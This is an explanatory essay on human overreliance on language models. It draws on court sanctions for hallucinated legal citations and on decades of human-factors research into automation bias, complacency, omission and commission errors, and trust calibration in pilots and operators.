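# Automation bias, complacency and trust calibration as sources for the idea of overreliance on language models

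## Overreliance on language models and the older study of automation

Overreliance on a language model means accepting output that one should have rejected or corrected. A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to compose replies to users, a small piece at a time. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A language model's replies read fluently whether or not they are true. In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales warned that such tools can produce answers that look coherent and plausible but are entirely wrong, and may cite sources that do not exist. Such inventions are usually called hallucinations.

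Companies that develop language models publish a report, often called a *system card*, with most major releases. It describes the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 discussed overreliance as one of those risks, and later cards have covered it in various forms.

Concern about overreliance on machines is much older than language models. Human factors is the applied science of how people work with machines and how design can prevent their errors. Its researchers had already spent decades studying pilots, clinicians and plant operators who followed faulty machines, stopped checking reliable ones, or refused help that would have benefited them.

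### An invented case in a court filing

The Utah Court of Appeals case *Garner v. Kadince* (2025) is a well-documented example of overreliance. An unlicensed law clerk used ChatGPT while drafting a petition for an interlocutory appeal (an appeal before the trial court has finished with the case). The petition cited a nonexistent case, *Royer v. Nelson*, with a year, volume and page number. Richard Bednar, one of the two lawyers responsible, signed and filed the petition without checking it. Opposing counsel could not find *Royer* in any legal database, only in ChatGPT. The court ordered Bednar to pay the other side's legal fees for the time they had spent on the matter and to donate $1,000, and it ordered both lawyers to refund their client's fees for the petition.

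The running example is a simplified version of this story. A legal assistant asks a language model for ten cases that support an argument. Nine are real, one is invented, and all ten go into the filing.

The numbers are simplified. The Utah opinion gives no total, and opposing counsel also complained about citations to cases that had nothing to do with the point at issue. But a single bad citation is sometimes enough to cause trouble. In *Versant Funding LLC v. Teras* (2025), the court demanded an explanation for one non-existent case, which the defendants' lawyers had already withdrawn.

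Someone who accepts every case on the list is right about nine of the ten, which feels like a decent record, but still files a defective document. If the assistant looks up three of the ten at random, the chance of catching the invented one is only three in ten. To be sure of catching it, the assistant has to be ready to look up all ten, so the model saves much less work than it seemed to.

The best count of such cases comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris who keeps a public database of court decisions involving hallucinated material. The database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, and stood at 117 a little more than halfway through the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and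 tools, and does not regard the total as large, all things considered.

That reading is plausible, but the database is limited evidence for it. With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only where a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. The database therefore omits errors that nobody noticed, and it doesn't count the filings in which AI did no harm. Meanwhile, use of the tools has risen, at least among young lawyers. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Fewer bad filings alongside more use suggests that the tools have improved, but it is poor evidence of whether anyone checks their output more carefully. An invented case is also about the easiest error to check,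 since one search exposes it. Hicks places arguments that subtly hurt the client at the other end of the range.

### Automation, reliance, misuse and disuse

A chatbot that suggests court cases is automation by the standard definition, as is an autopilot. *Trust in automation*, a widely cited 2004 review by Lee and See, defines automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". An autopilot controls a process, while a language model that picks ten cases and summarises them selects data and transforms information. The review also lists information retrieval, alongside aviation and shipping, among the fields where sophisticated automation was appearing.

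The definition of automation is broad enough to cover very different systems. An autopilot has a limited set of functions, while a language model will attempt almost any request, so a finding about one may or may not apply to the other.

*Reliance* is the behaviour of using or following a machine's output. Lee and See strictly distinguish it from trust, which they treat as an attitude. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. An operator can trust a machine and still leave it switched off, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on output they don't trust. An assistant with an hour left before a deadline might paste in all ten cases despite serious doubts about them. Someone who looked only at the filing could easily mistake this reliance for trust.

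Reliance also comes in degrees. Lee and See mostly write as if people either engage a machine or don't, though they admit they do this for convenience. An assistant who treats the model's list of cases as leads, reads them and drops the one that can't be found has also relied on the model, but much less.

Lee and See describe two ways reliance goes wrong, using terms that Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley published in 1997. *Misuse* is relying on automation when one should not, and *disuse* is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See's examples of too much trust are pilots who failed to take manual control while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. In a case of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers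 and so lost much of their benefit.

In system cards, "misuse" generally means using a model to do harm, for instance to write malware. Parasuraman and Riley use the word for a well-meaning person who inadvertently goes beyond what the machine can safely do. AI companies' closer term for this is "overreliance".

In the legal example, filing all ten cases is misuse. Disuse would be discovering the invented case, discarding the whole list and going to court without the nine good precedents. Disuse leads to no sanctions and no database entry, so it is much harder to count. Whether something counts as disuse also depends on what the person was trying to achieve. Hicks notes that some law schools, including Berkeley's, now bar AI from most coursework. It is hard to call these bans disuse, because coursework is meant to teach students to do the research themselves.

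### Three explanations for one bad citation

A researcher who sees only the finished filing, with its nine real cases and one invented one, cannot tell whether the assistant followed wrong advice, failed to check, or overestimated the tool. Human factors researchers gave each of these failures its own concept and its own kind of experiment, and the real court cases show why that was sensible.

Following wrong advice from a computer is a form of *automation bias*. For example, the model offers a case, and the assistant accepts it instead of searching and weighing the sources. The typical experiment gives people a computer aid that is sometimes wrong and counts how often they follow it. According to the account given to the court, the lawyer in *Versant* had never used AI for legal research before, so a long run of good results from the same tool can't have led him to accept the invented case.

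Failing to check a machine's work depends on where people direct their attention over time. Researchers call this failure *complacency*, and they study it by giving people a machine that is usually right, keeping them busy with other tasks, and seeing whether they notice when it fails. The Colorado lawyer Zachariah Crabill described something very similar after filing a motion with invented cases. He had checked some earlier answers and found them accurate. According to court documents quoted by Above the Law, a legal news site, this "accuracy of prior validated responses" was part of the reason it never dawned on him that the technology could be deceptive.

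A person may also simply believe that a tool can do something it can't. The relevant concept is *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches what the machine can do. To study it, a researcher has to measure what people think of a machine as well as how it performs. An Indiana lawyer named Ramirez told a federal court that he had used AI for other legal work, such as drafting agreements, and did not know it could make up cases. Court Watch reports that he made no attempt to verify the citations, and that the judge found invented cases in three of his briefs. Not checking was almost reasonable given what he believed, because someone who thinks a tool can't invent cases has little reason to look them up.

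All three lawyers were explaining themselves to a judge, so they had reason to say they didn't know rather than that they didn't bother. Their accounts are weak evidence of what they were thinking, but they do show that one explanation can be true without the other. A legal assistant could know that one case in ten is invented and skip the check anyway because the phone keeps ringing. Another could trust the model completely and still look up every case because the firm insists on it. A warning about error rates would do little for the distracted assistant, who already knows them.

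The running example omits that the lawyers in the Utah case told the Utah Court of Appeals they had not known their clerk was using ChatGPT. So Bednar can hardly have trusted the model too much, though he may have trusted the clerk too much. Research on automation applies to what the clerk did, and much less to Bednar signing the filing.

Judges mostly do not need these distinctions. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, placed the breach at the moment of signing and filing. It generally does not matter to the court whether a machine or the lawyer made up the falsehood. That rule works well for assigning responsibility, but it is less useful to someone designing a tool or working routine to prevent the next such filing, because the right design depends on the cause.

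Writers on AI also often fail to distinguish the causes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and includes under that term reduced vigilance, excessive trust, and following the machine despite contrary evidence. The broad term is harmless as a label for a family of problems, but using it to describe what a given experiment measured would lose most of the detail.

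### Did the system cards use the older research?

When OpenAI wrote about overreliance in 2023, researchers had been studying closely related failures in people's use of automation for about three decades. Evidence is still needed to show that OpenAI's idea came from that research, because it could have reached the system card in several ways. The card's writers may have read the experiments, or learned the conclusions second-hand from a review article or a colleague. They may also have noticed the problem themselves while watching people use a chatbot.

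The historical question is whether developers used the earlier research when they described overreliance in their system cards, or reached or repeated its conclusions without it.

A citation is the best evidence that a document draws on the older automation research, provided that the cited work supports the sentence citing it. Distinctive vocabulary is the next best evidence. Kahn and colleagues divide automation bias into errors of *omission* (failing to act because the machine gave no alert) and *commission* (following its wrong directions). That pair of terms comes from the cockpit research, and hardly anyone would come up with it independently. A similar general conclusion is much weaker evidence. A central finding of the complacency literature is that people stop checking a tool that has been right so far, and Crabill came close to the same conclusion in a court filing, presumably without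 having read any of that literature. Missing citations do little to show that the research wasn't used, since system cards are company reports and cite unevenly.

Whether developers drew on the older findings is a separate question from whether those findings hold for language models. A developer could borrow accurately from research that doesn't apply to language models, or independently rediscover what pilots' instructors had known since the 1990s.

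In outline, the history runs as follows:

- 1990s: Researchers run the main early experiments on complacency and automation bias, many of them with simulated flight tasks. Parasuraman and Riley set out misuse and disuse in 1997.
- 2004: Lee and See publish their review of trust in automation.
- 2000s and early 2010s: Medical researchers test whether wrong computer advice leads clinicians astray.
- 2022: Researchers at Microsoft review the existing studies of overreliance on AI.
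- March 2023: OpenAI publishes the GPT-4 system card, with a discussion of overreliance.
- 2024 to 2026: Some later cards turn to *emotional reliance*, which is dependence on a model for companionship or support, whether or not its answers are correct.

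## Automation bias in the cockpit: following wrong advice and missing what is not flagged

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the concept of automation bias in the 1990s through experiments with NASA's Ames Research Center. Airlines and aviation agencies were adding computers to cockpits, partly to reduce human error. Mosier and Skitka suspected that the computers were also causing a new kind of error.

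In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined the term as errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and a cue here is any information a pilot gets from the machine, including a warning message or the lack of one. A pilot who sees an engine fire message could check the engine's temperature and the other instruments before acting. The shortcut is to rely on the message alone, which saves effort and usually gives the right answer because the machine is usually right.

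In a 2000 interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics*, Skitka offered several reasons why people rely on automation as a shortcut. People prefer to think as little as they can. They make less effort when they share a job with other people, and seem to do the same when they share it with a computer. They also tend to defer to authority, and many assume that a computer is smarter than they are. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments mostly counted errors and provided much less evidence about which tendencies caused them.

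*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses "automation bias" as loosely as Kahn and colleagues do, to mean over-reliance in general. Mosier and Skitka's definition also includes a cause, which is that the operator follows the automated cue instead of looking and thinking. An operator who carefully weighs every instrument and still sides with a faulty computer has relied on it too much, but does not fit their definition.

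### Omission and commission errors

Mosier and Skitka divided the errors into omissions, where a person misses a problem that the aid did not detect, and commissions, where a person follows the aid's wrong instruction. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five of the experiments, Skitka specifies that in a commission error the person either fails to verify the instruction or follows it despite contrary information.

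In the legal example, filing the invented case is a commission error. For an omission error, suppose instead that the assistant writes the brief alone and asks the model to look for problems. The model lists two typing errors but does not flag that a higher court has overturned one of the cited decisions. The assistant corrects the typing errors and files the brief.

That is an omission error only if the assistant would otherwise have caught the overturned decision. People also miss problems when they work without computers, so a count of missed problems doesn't show that the computer caused them. The example is also harder to classify than a cockpit error. If the model had added that the remaining citations were fine, the assistant would have been following wrong advice as well as missing a problem. The errors in Mosier and Skitka's experiments were easier to sort because the aids either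 displayed a message or did not.

Joachim Meyer, who studied how people respond to warnings, drew a closely related distinction in 2001. *Compliance* is acting when a warning system signals a problem. *Reliance*, in Meyer's sense, is holding back when the system signals none. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much of Meyer's reliance leads to omission errors. (Lee and See use "reliance" for both kinds of behaviour, as do most writers on AI.)

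The distinction matters because a machine's alarms may deserve more or less trust than its silence. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast but has never missed a fire, its owner has good reason both to check the kitchen before calling the fire brigade and to sleep soundly while the alarm is quiet. Asking the owner how much they trust the alarm overall would miss most of this difference.

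### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

In their 1998 experiment, Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. According to Aviation Today, the route ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the displays closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400.

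In one event, the system that alerts the crew to engine trouble falsely warned of a fire, and the other instruments showed no sign of one. While preparing for the flights, the pilots had been reminded of five other indicators of an engine fire that they could check. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

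Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been present. If a pilot sincerely reports having checked the other instruments, an accident investigator cannot tell from that report alone whether the pilot misread them or never looked. For the same reason, asking people whether they verified a machine's output is a poor way to find out.

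The fire event is strong evidence that trained professionals will act on a computer's message against their own stated standard. It is weaker evidence that automation caused the behaviour, because every pilot had the alerting system. Pilots might react just as fast to an old-fashioned fire bell. They may also expect emergencies in a simulator, since simulators are largely used to rehearse them.

Aviation Today describes an experiment by other researchers that did vary the equipment. Of the crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically, 75% shut down an engine, compared with 25% of the pilots who used traditional paper checklists. So at least some of the difference seems to come from the equipment.

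### Students with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the cleanest comparison in 1999. Half of the 80 students in the study worked with an automated aid and half worked without one. Skitka's report to NASA describes the full set-up.

Each student sat in front of a screen divided into four parts. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving circle, which took more steady attention than any other task. A second part showed the student's aircraft moving across a map past coloured triangles, and the student had to press a matching button for each triangle. A third showed four gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, the student had about ten seconds to press the right button before the gauge reset itself. The fourth part was for the aid, which announced events and recommended responses. Students without the aid had to spot all the events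 themselves.

The students flew eight "flights" of a little more than eight minutes each, with 100 events in total. The aid handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted on the other six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were always accurate, so a student who noticed a conflict had no reason to doubt the instruments.

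| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Total correct, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. (One sentence in the discussion implies 35% for the aided group, but the averages give 41%, as does Aviation Today's account of the published article.) This is very direct evidence of omission errors. Both groups did the same task and faced the same events, so the ordinary human tendency to miss things can't explain the gap.

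The commission errors are more striking but harder to interpret. Students followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them. Students could not make this kind of error without the aid, so there was no comparison group, and Skitka treats the 65% as a baseline.

The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. The aid was 94% reliable both at announcing events and in the instructions it gave, but the students' average estimates were 81% and 82%, respectively. On average, they believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong.

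Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, as did those who believed it made them more accurate. Skitka also writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the results somewhat contradictory. This looks like a misreading, because the measure was the students' estimate of how often the aid *failed*, and higher estimates went with fewer errors. A simpler reading is that students who expected more failures were more careful, which would remove the contradiction.

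The setting was little like a cockpit. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and missing a gauge had no consequences for them. Each student also had only six chances to make each type of error, so individual scores are imprecise even where the group averages are clear.

### When following the aid is sensible

The bottom row of the table shows that the group with the aid did better. A student who always followed the aid and never checked a gauge would have scored 88, compared with the 83.7 that students averaged without it. When an aid is right that often and checking takes effort, it is hard to call the students irrational for following it.

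On the 88 ordinary events, students with the aid gave on average about eleven more correct responses than students without it. Their total was only five higher, so they must have given about six fewer on the twelve events where the aid failed. The aid was still a net benefit if every event matters equally. The advantage would disappear if a mistake on one of the twelve were about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary mistake. It would also disappear if the aid failed on about 20 events in 100 and the students behaved the same way, though they might well have been more careful with a worse aid.

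In a real cockpit, some errors are much worse than others, as shutting down a healthy engine is much worse than making a routine radio call late. But real flight systems fail far less often than the aid in the experiment did. Experimenters need enough failures to measure, and this makes checking look more worthwhile than it would be with a machine that fails once in ten thousand events. With such a machine, the value of checking depends heavily on how bad that one failure would be.

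The students could also have used the aid as a prompt and checked the gauges before pressing anything, which would have been better than either following it blindly or working alone. The gauges were on the same screen and always accurate. The joystick task does not seem to have left the aided students too busy to look, since the unaided students watched all the instruments themselves and did not do significantly worse at the joystick task. The unaided students' 3% miss rate makes their performance look somewhat better than it was, because any button press counted as noticing an event, even the wrong one. On ordinary events, where only the right response counted, they scored 82%. Checking the instruments therefore did not guarantee a correct response, but it was feasible and would have exposed many of the aid's mistakes.

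The pilots are a more convincing case than the students because we can judge them by their own standard, without working out what a reasonable person would have done. They said in a questionnaire that a fire message without other signs did not justify shutting down the engine, yet they shut it down. It is easier to believe that they skipped a check under pressure than that they were wrong about their own job in a calm moment. They would have to have been wrong in the questionnaire if a pilot facing a possible fire is right to act before checking.

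So the objection is strong against the simplest version of the concept, which treats every error made by following a machine as a sign of bias. A commission error shows that the person acted wrongly on that occasion. Calling it a bias also requires arguing that checking was worth the effort, given how often the machine fails and how serious the consequences are.

### Failing to look or failing to believe

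A student who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked, seen the conflict, and believed the computer anyway. A clearer display might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that made the conflict obvious. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines. There is a bang and a smell of smoke. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire and recommends turning it off, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student chose an engine 18 times. The stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges varied, and the nearest airport was either close or far away. Each choice scored +1 if it agreed with the computer and −1 if it agreed with the gauges. The combinations were balanced, so a student with no preference for either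 source should average about zero.

The average was 0.01. Similar scenarios about an overheating car (69 students) and a nuclear reactor (61 students) gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. In the plane scenario, most students picked the source with the higher stated reliability. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mostly because they fail to look, and considered this the most encouraging result in the report because a deep-seated preference for computers would be very hard to correct.

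That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. In the scenarios, students knew each source's reliability as a percentage and had all the time they needed, unlike pilots. The averages also hid some disagreement in the plane scenario, where scores clustered on either side of zero, with some students leaning towards the computer and others towards the gauges. Later experiments with automated aids suggest that commission errors can arise when people check incompletely, discount the evidence against the machine, or look at that evidence without taking it in.

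The car and reactor scenarios also provided evidence for a rival explanation. For half the students, the computer reported a fault and the gauges showed nothing wrong. For the other half, the gauges showed a fault and the computer reported none. Students tended to side with whichever source indicated that action was needed. In the reactor scenario, the average was +0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated that one was needed. These averages are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, which suggests that the students cared about taking action and hardly at all about whether a computer had proposed it.

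This seriously complicates the flight experiments, because the aid's wrong instructions always called for action, while the gauges usually implied that people should do nothing or something else. The false fire message also called for action. So some of what Mosier and Skitka counted as commission errors may have come from a general preference for acting when in doubt. That preference is sometimes reasonable. In the car scenario, it appeared when pulling over was safe but not when the driver was in a dangerous part of town. In the reactor scenario, it was strongest when doing nothing might release radioactivity.

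The omission errors don't have this problem. When an aid fails to announce an event, there is no recommendation to act on, so the comparison with unaided students is still valid.

### Accountability, a second crew member and training

Mosier and Skitka also tested ways of reducing the errors, and most of the obvious ones did disappointingly little.

One idea was to make people accountable, so that they expect to have to justify their performance to someone. Mosier and colleagues did this with some of the pilots in the 1998 experiment and found no significant effect. But pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. The experimental accountability may also have added little because professional pilots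 already answer for their performance every working day.

Students were easier to influence. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability can apparently reduce errors, but the evidence for this comes from people who otherwise had nothing at stake.

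Another idea was to add a second person. Two people might notice more than one person would, and people sometimes try harder around others, but they also sometimes slack off. Skitka cites earlier research in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a watch-keeping task as people working alone. To test whether a second person helped, Skitka had 144 students do the simulated flying task, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch the instruments and did two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

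In the student experiment, adding a second person made no significant difference to either type of error. Automation bias also persisted in a parallel NASA simulation with two-person crews of real pilots, although that study had no solo pilots for comparison. The student result is evidence against assuming that a second person will solve the problem, but a second person could still help. Scores varied a lot between crews, and with 48 crews in each group, the experiment would more likely than not have missed an improvement of half an error out of six.

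The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Some students learned that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others learned that they *must*. A third group was also told that they must check, and learned what omission and commission errors are and that people tend to make them. Independently of the training, half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

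Neither the word "Verify" nor the order to check had a significant effect. Teaching crews about the errors themselves was the only remedy in the experiment that worked, and it worked only partially. Crews who had this training still followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.31 for crews who were only ordered to check and 3.84 for those who knew only that they could. The trained crews flew straight after the training and a short practice session, so the improvement may not last.

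Even this training had no measurable effect on omission errors. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, regardless of their training or whether they had a partner. These errors are harder to reduce because nothing appears on the screen when the aid misses an event. A person can check an instruction when it appears, but can catch a missed event only by already watching the gauges.

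## Complacency: why people stop checking a machine that is usually right

*Complacency* is checking a machine less than the situation requires, typically because the machine has been reliable and other tasks compete for attention. Researchers study whether a person is still watching the gauges when an aid misses something. They mostly use the word to describe behaviour, in which people look less often and so miss more faults, rather than the smugness it suggests in everyday speech.

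Complacency differs from automation bias in that it concerns monitoring rather than a decision. The students who made commission errors decided to follow their aid's wrong instructions. A complacent operator may have no decision to make, because nothing on the screen requires one. A legal assistant who looks up every case the model cites in the first month, a third of them in the second and none by the fourth has become complacent, even if the model has not yet invented a case.

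Complacency and automation bias overlap in places. Parasuraman and Riley made roughly the same division when they described misuse as overreliance that can lead to failures of monitoring or to decision biases. But omission errors fit both concepts, and a complacency researcher could fairly treat Mosier and Skitka's results on them as evidence of complacency too. Romeo and Conti report that researchers still disagree about whether these are two phenomena or one, and they use the terms interchangeably.

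### Monitoring with and without other work

An early experiment looked for complacency in air traffic control and mostly did not find it. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, gave 40 students a two-hour session at a simulated radar screen showing 16 aircraft. The hard part was noticing when two aircraft on the same flight path had the same altitude. Half the students had an aid that announced these pairs. The experimenters warned these students that the aid would miss a few pairs and that catching those was an important part of the job. The aid missed two of 24 pairs, one about 15 minutes into the session and the other near the end.

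Of the 40 pairs that the aid missed (two for each of 20 students), the aided students caught 35 and the unaided students caught 36. But the aid slowed students at first. Aided students took 28 seconds on average to notice the first missed pair, compared with 14 seconds for the unaided students. By the end of the session the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, mainly because the unaided students had slowed down.

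Thackray and Touchstone had predicted nearly the opposite, that students would depend more and more on the aid. But with only two failures per student, the experiment could easily have failed to show a moderate difference in detection. All the students' misses came in the last half-hour, when 15 of the 20 students with the aid and 16 of the 20 without it caught the pair that the aid missed.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found a much larger effect when people had more to do. Participants in their flight simulation had three jobs at once. They kept a moving target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while automation monitored the system for malfunctions. The automation sometimes missed a malfunction, and the participants had to catch it. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied over time for others.

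*Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh et al., 1993) reports results from 24 non-pilots who did these tasks. People whose automation had constant reliability detected significantly fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Lee and See give detection rates of 53.4% and 18.7% for two groups in the constant condition. If the groups were the same size, the average was about 36%, so these participants missed nearly two-thirds of the failures.

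Parasuraman and colleagues also had people monitor the system with no other task. They then detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. So people stop watching a reliable machine only when they also have something else to do. This would explain why Thackray and Touchstone's students, who had only the radar screen to watch, did so well. Parasuraman and colleagues called their results the first empirical evidence that complacency caused by automation affects performance.

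The experiment varied how consistent the automation was, which is slightly different from how good it was. When a machine's performance keeps rising and falling, people have repeated reasons to check it. A machine with 1% errors might plausibly get fewer checks than one with 5% errors, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Parasuraman and Riley list reliability, consistency and workload as separate influences on monitoring.

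The other condition, having something else to do, may also be too narrow. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review that found automation bias in single-task settings too, and found that mental load mattered more than the number of tasks. The harder it was to verify the automation's work, the more likely people were to trust it too much. A lawyer reading a brief has only one task, for example, but checking whether each case supports the argument is demanding.

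Parasuraman's group later found similar monitoring failures in experienced pilots, and in experiments where the automation failed only once. One effective remedy was to hand the automated task back to the person for a while. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, published in 2000, treats the benefit of intermittent manual control as well established. Its computer simulation, built from simple linked units that learn from experience, reproduces the basic complacency effect, the advantage of variable reliability, the effect of task complexity and the recovery after manual control. The simulation's designers already knew these results, so the match is a fairly weak test, but it suggests that ordinary learning could produce the pattern without smugness or laziness.

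### High scorers who detected more failures

Singh et al. also gave their participants the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire meant to measure a person's tendency to become complacent. In the constant-reliability condition, high scorers detected 53.4% of failures and low scorers detected 18.7%, the reverse of the expected result.

Lee and See connect this to research on trust between people. People who readily trust others are no more gullible than other people, and in one study they were better at predicting who would prove trustworthy. Lee and See suggest that high-trust people may also be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though they say the idea needs more research.

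According to the original study's abstract, those with higher scores among the high scorers detected *fewer* failures, with a correlation of −0.42. Although high scorers did better than low scorers, the highest scorers seem to have done worse than the moderately high ones.

I would not build a theory of personality on either number, and neither should a designer.

Dividing 24 people by condition and by score leaves only about six in each group, if the split was even. A correlation of −0.42 among a dozen high scorers would also be compatible with no relationship. Singh et al. call the relationship modest. What people were doing at the time predicts their monitoring much better than this questionnaire does.

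### The right amount of checking

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention, objected that missing a fault doesn't show that someone was complacent. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes a 2000 paper in which Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote that calling behaviour complacent means blaming "the operator for failure to detect signals". The operator may have missed them because the system was badly designed.

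A person monitoring several instruments cannot watch them all constantly. It makes sense to look often at the ones that change quickly or fail often, and rarely at the reliable ones. Even someone who follows the best possible schedule will miss some faults that happen between looks, so a count of missed faults can't show complacency. To show it, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked, and then show that they looked less often than that.

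In a simple case, a check is worth making when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm from missing it, exceeds the effort of checking. Suppose a check takes five minutes. If 20% of outputs are wrong, checking is worthwhile when a missed error would be worse than losing 25 minutes. If 1% are wrong, a missed error would have to be worse than losing 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours. An invented case in a court filing can easily be worse than that, so the legal assistant should still look up every case. It is sensible to skip the check when the only risk is a clumsy sentence in an internal memo.

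*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this kind of calculation for a flight simulation with several tasks. It rates the efficiency of different ways of dividing attention, finds the most efficient, and compares it with data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which supports the claim that something was wrong with their monitoring. But they became more efficient over time. If growing trust had made them complacent, they should have become less efficient, so the paper concludes that complacency does not explain their poor performance.

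Thackray and Touchstone's results also fit badly with a gradual slide into complacency, since the aid slowed students most when it first failed. Oddly, though, the sampling model's best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas the simple calculation above recommends checking a more reliable machine less often. The model's conclusions presumably depend a lot on the penalties it assigns. Moray is right to demand a standard, but a standard is only as good as its assumptions about how much harm a missed fault does.

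### Complacency as a label

In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made the more basic criticism that complacency is a "folk model", an explanation that sounds convincing because everyone already knows the word. A crew is said to have missed a fault because they were complacent, but the evidence that they were complacent is that they missed the fault. The explanation renames the failure, and no evidence could count against it.

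Accident reports provide some support for this. Aerossurance describes a study of track workers by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, which found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of incidents going back to 2005, more than any other factor. A label that fits so many incidents is little help in preventing any particular one. In a near miss close to Doncaster in 2015, a team walked back from lunch with trains still running because they had made an earlier walk that way without trouble. The team agreed that complacency was a factor, but the account of the earlier walk is much more useful than that word.

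Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist whose work Aerossurance discusses, proposed in 2012 that investigators instead ask whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. This is an improvement because the two answers call for different remedies. But "high risk tolerance" could become just as circular if the only evidence for it is that someone took a risk.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to the critics in 2008. They argued that complacency and related concepts are scientific because researchers can measure them separately from the failures they are supposed to explain and use them to make predictions that could turn out to be false. For example, a researcher can track people's eye movements to see whether those who miss a fault looked at the relevant display less often. The 1993 experiments also did more than give missed faults a new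 name, because they showed that monitoring failed when people had competing tasks but not when they had none.

The reply works well for laboratory research but much less well for accident investigations, which usually have no record of where anyone was looking. Even in the laboratory, a low detection rate can have other causes. Alberdi et al. argue that complacency often seems the natural explanation when the real cause is complicated decision-making under uncertainty, which depends on the case, the person's skills and the computer's design.

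### Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention. In their model, features of the machine, such as its reliability and consistency, and features of the person, such as their attitude to technology, affect how ready the person is to leave the machine unchecked. When the workload is high and other tasks compete for attention, this readiness leads the person to look at the underlying information less often, or to look at it without properly taking it in.

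For a while nothing bad happens, because the machine is usually right. Each uneventful hour seems to confirm that checking was unnecessary, so the person checks less. They then miss a problem if the machine fails to warn them about it, and they may follow its advice when it is wrong. Noticing a failure makes them check more, at least for a time.

The model explains why the same remedies so often fail. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. Telling people to verify everything does not reduce the number of other things they must attend to, which is consistent with Skitka's experiment, where the word "Verify" did not help.

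Attention probably doesn't fully explain why people follow wrong advice. Romeo and Conti note that some aspects of automation bias come from how people make decisions. Skitka's written scenarios suggest the same, because people leaned towards whichever source called for action even when they had plenty of time to look. The model is also broad enough to fit almost any result after the fact, so it is most useful for choosing what to vary in an experiment.

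### When a better machine lets more errors through

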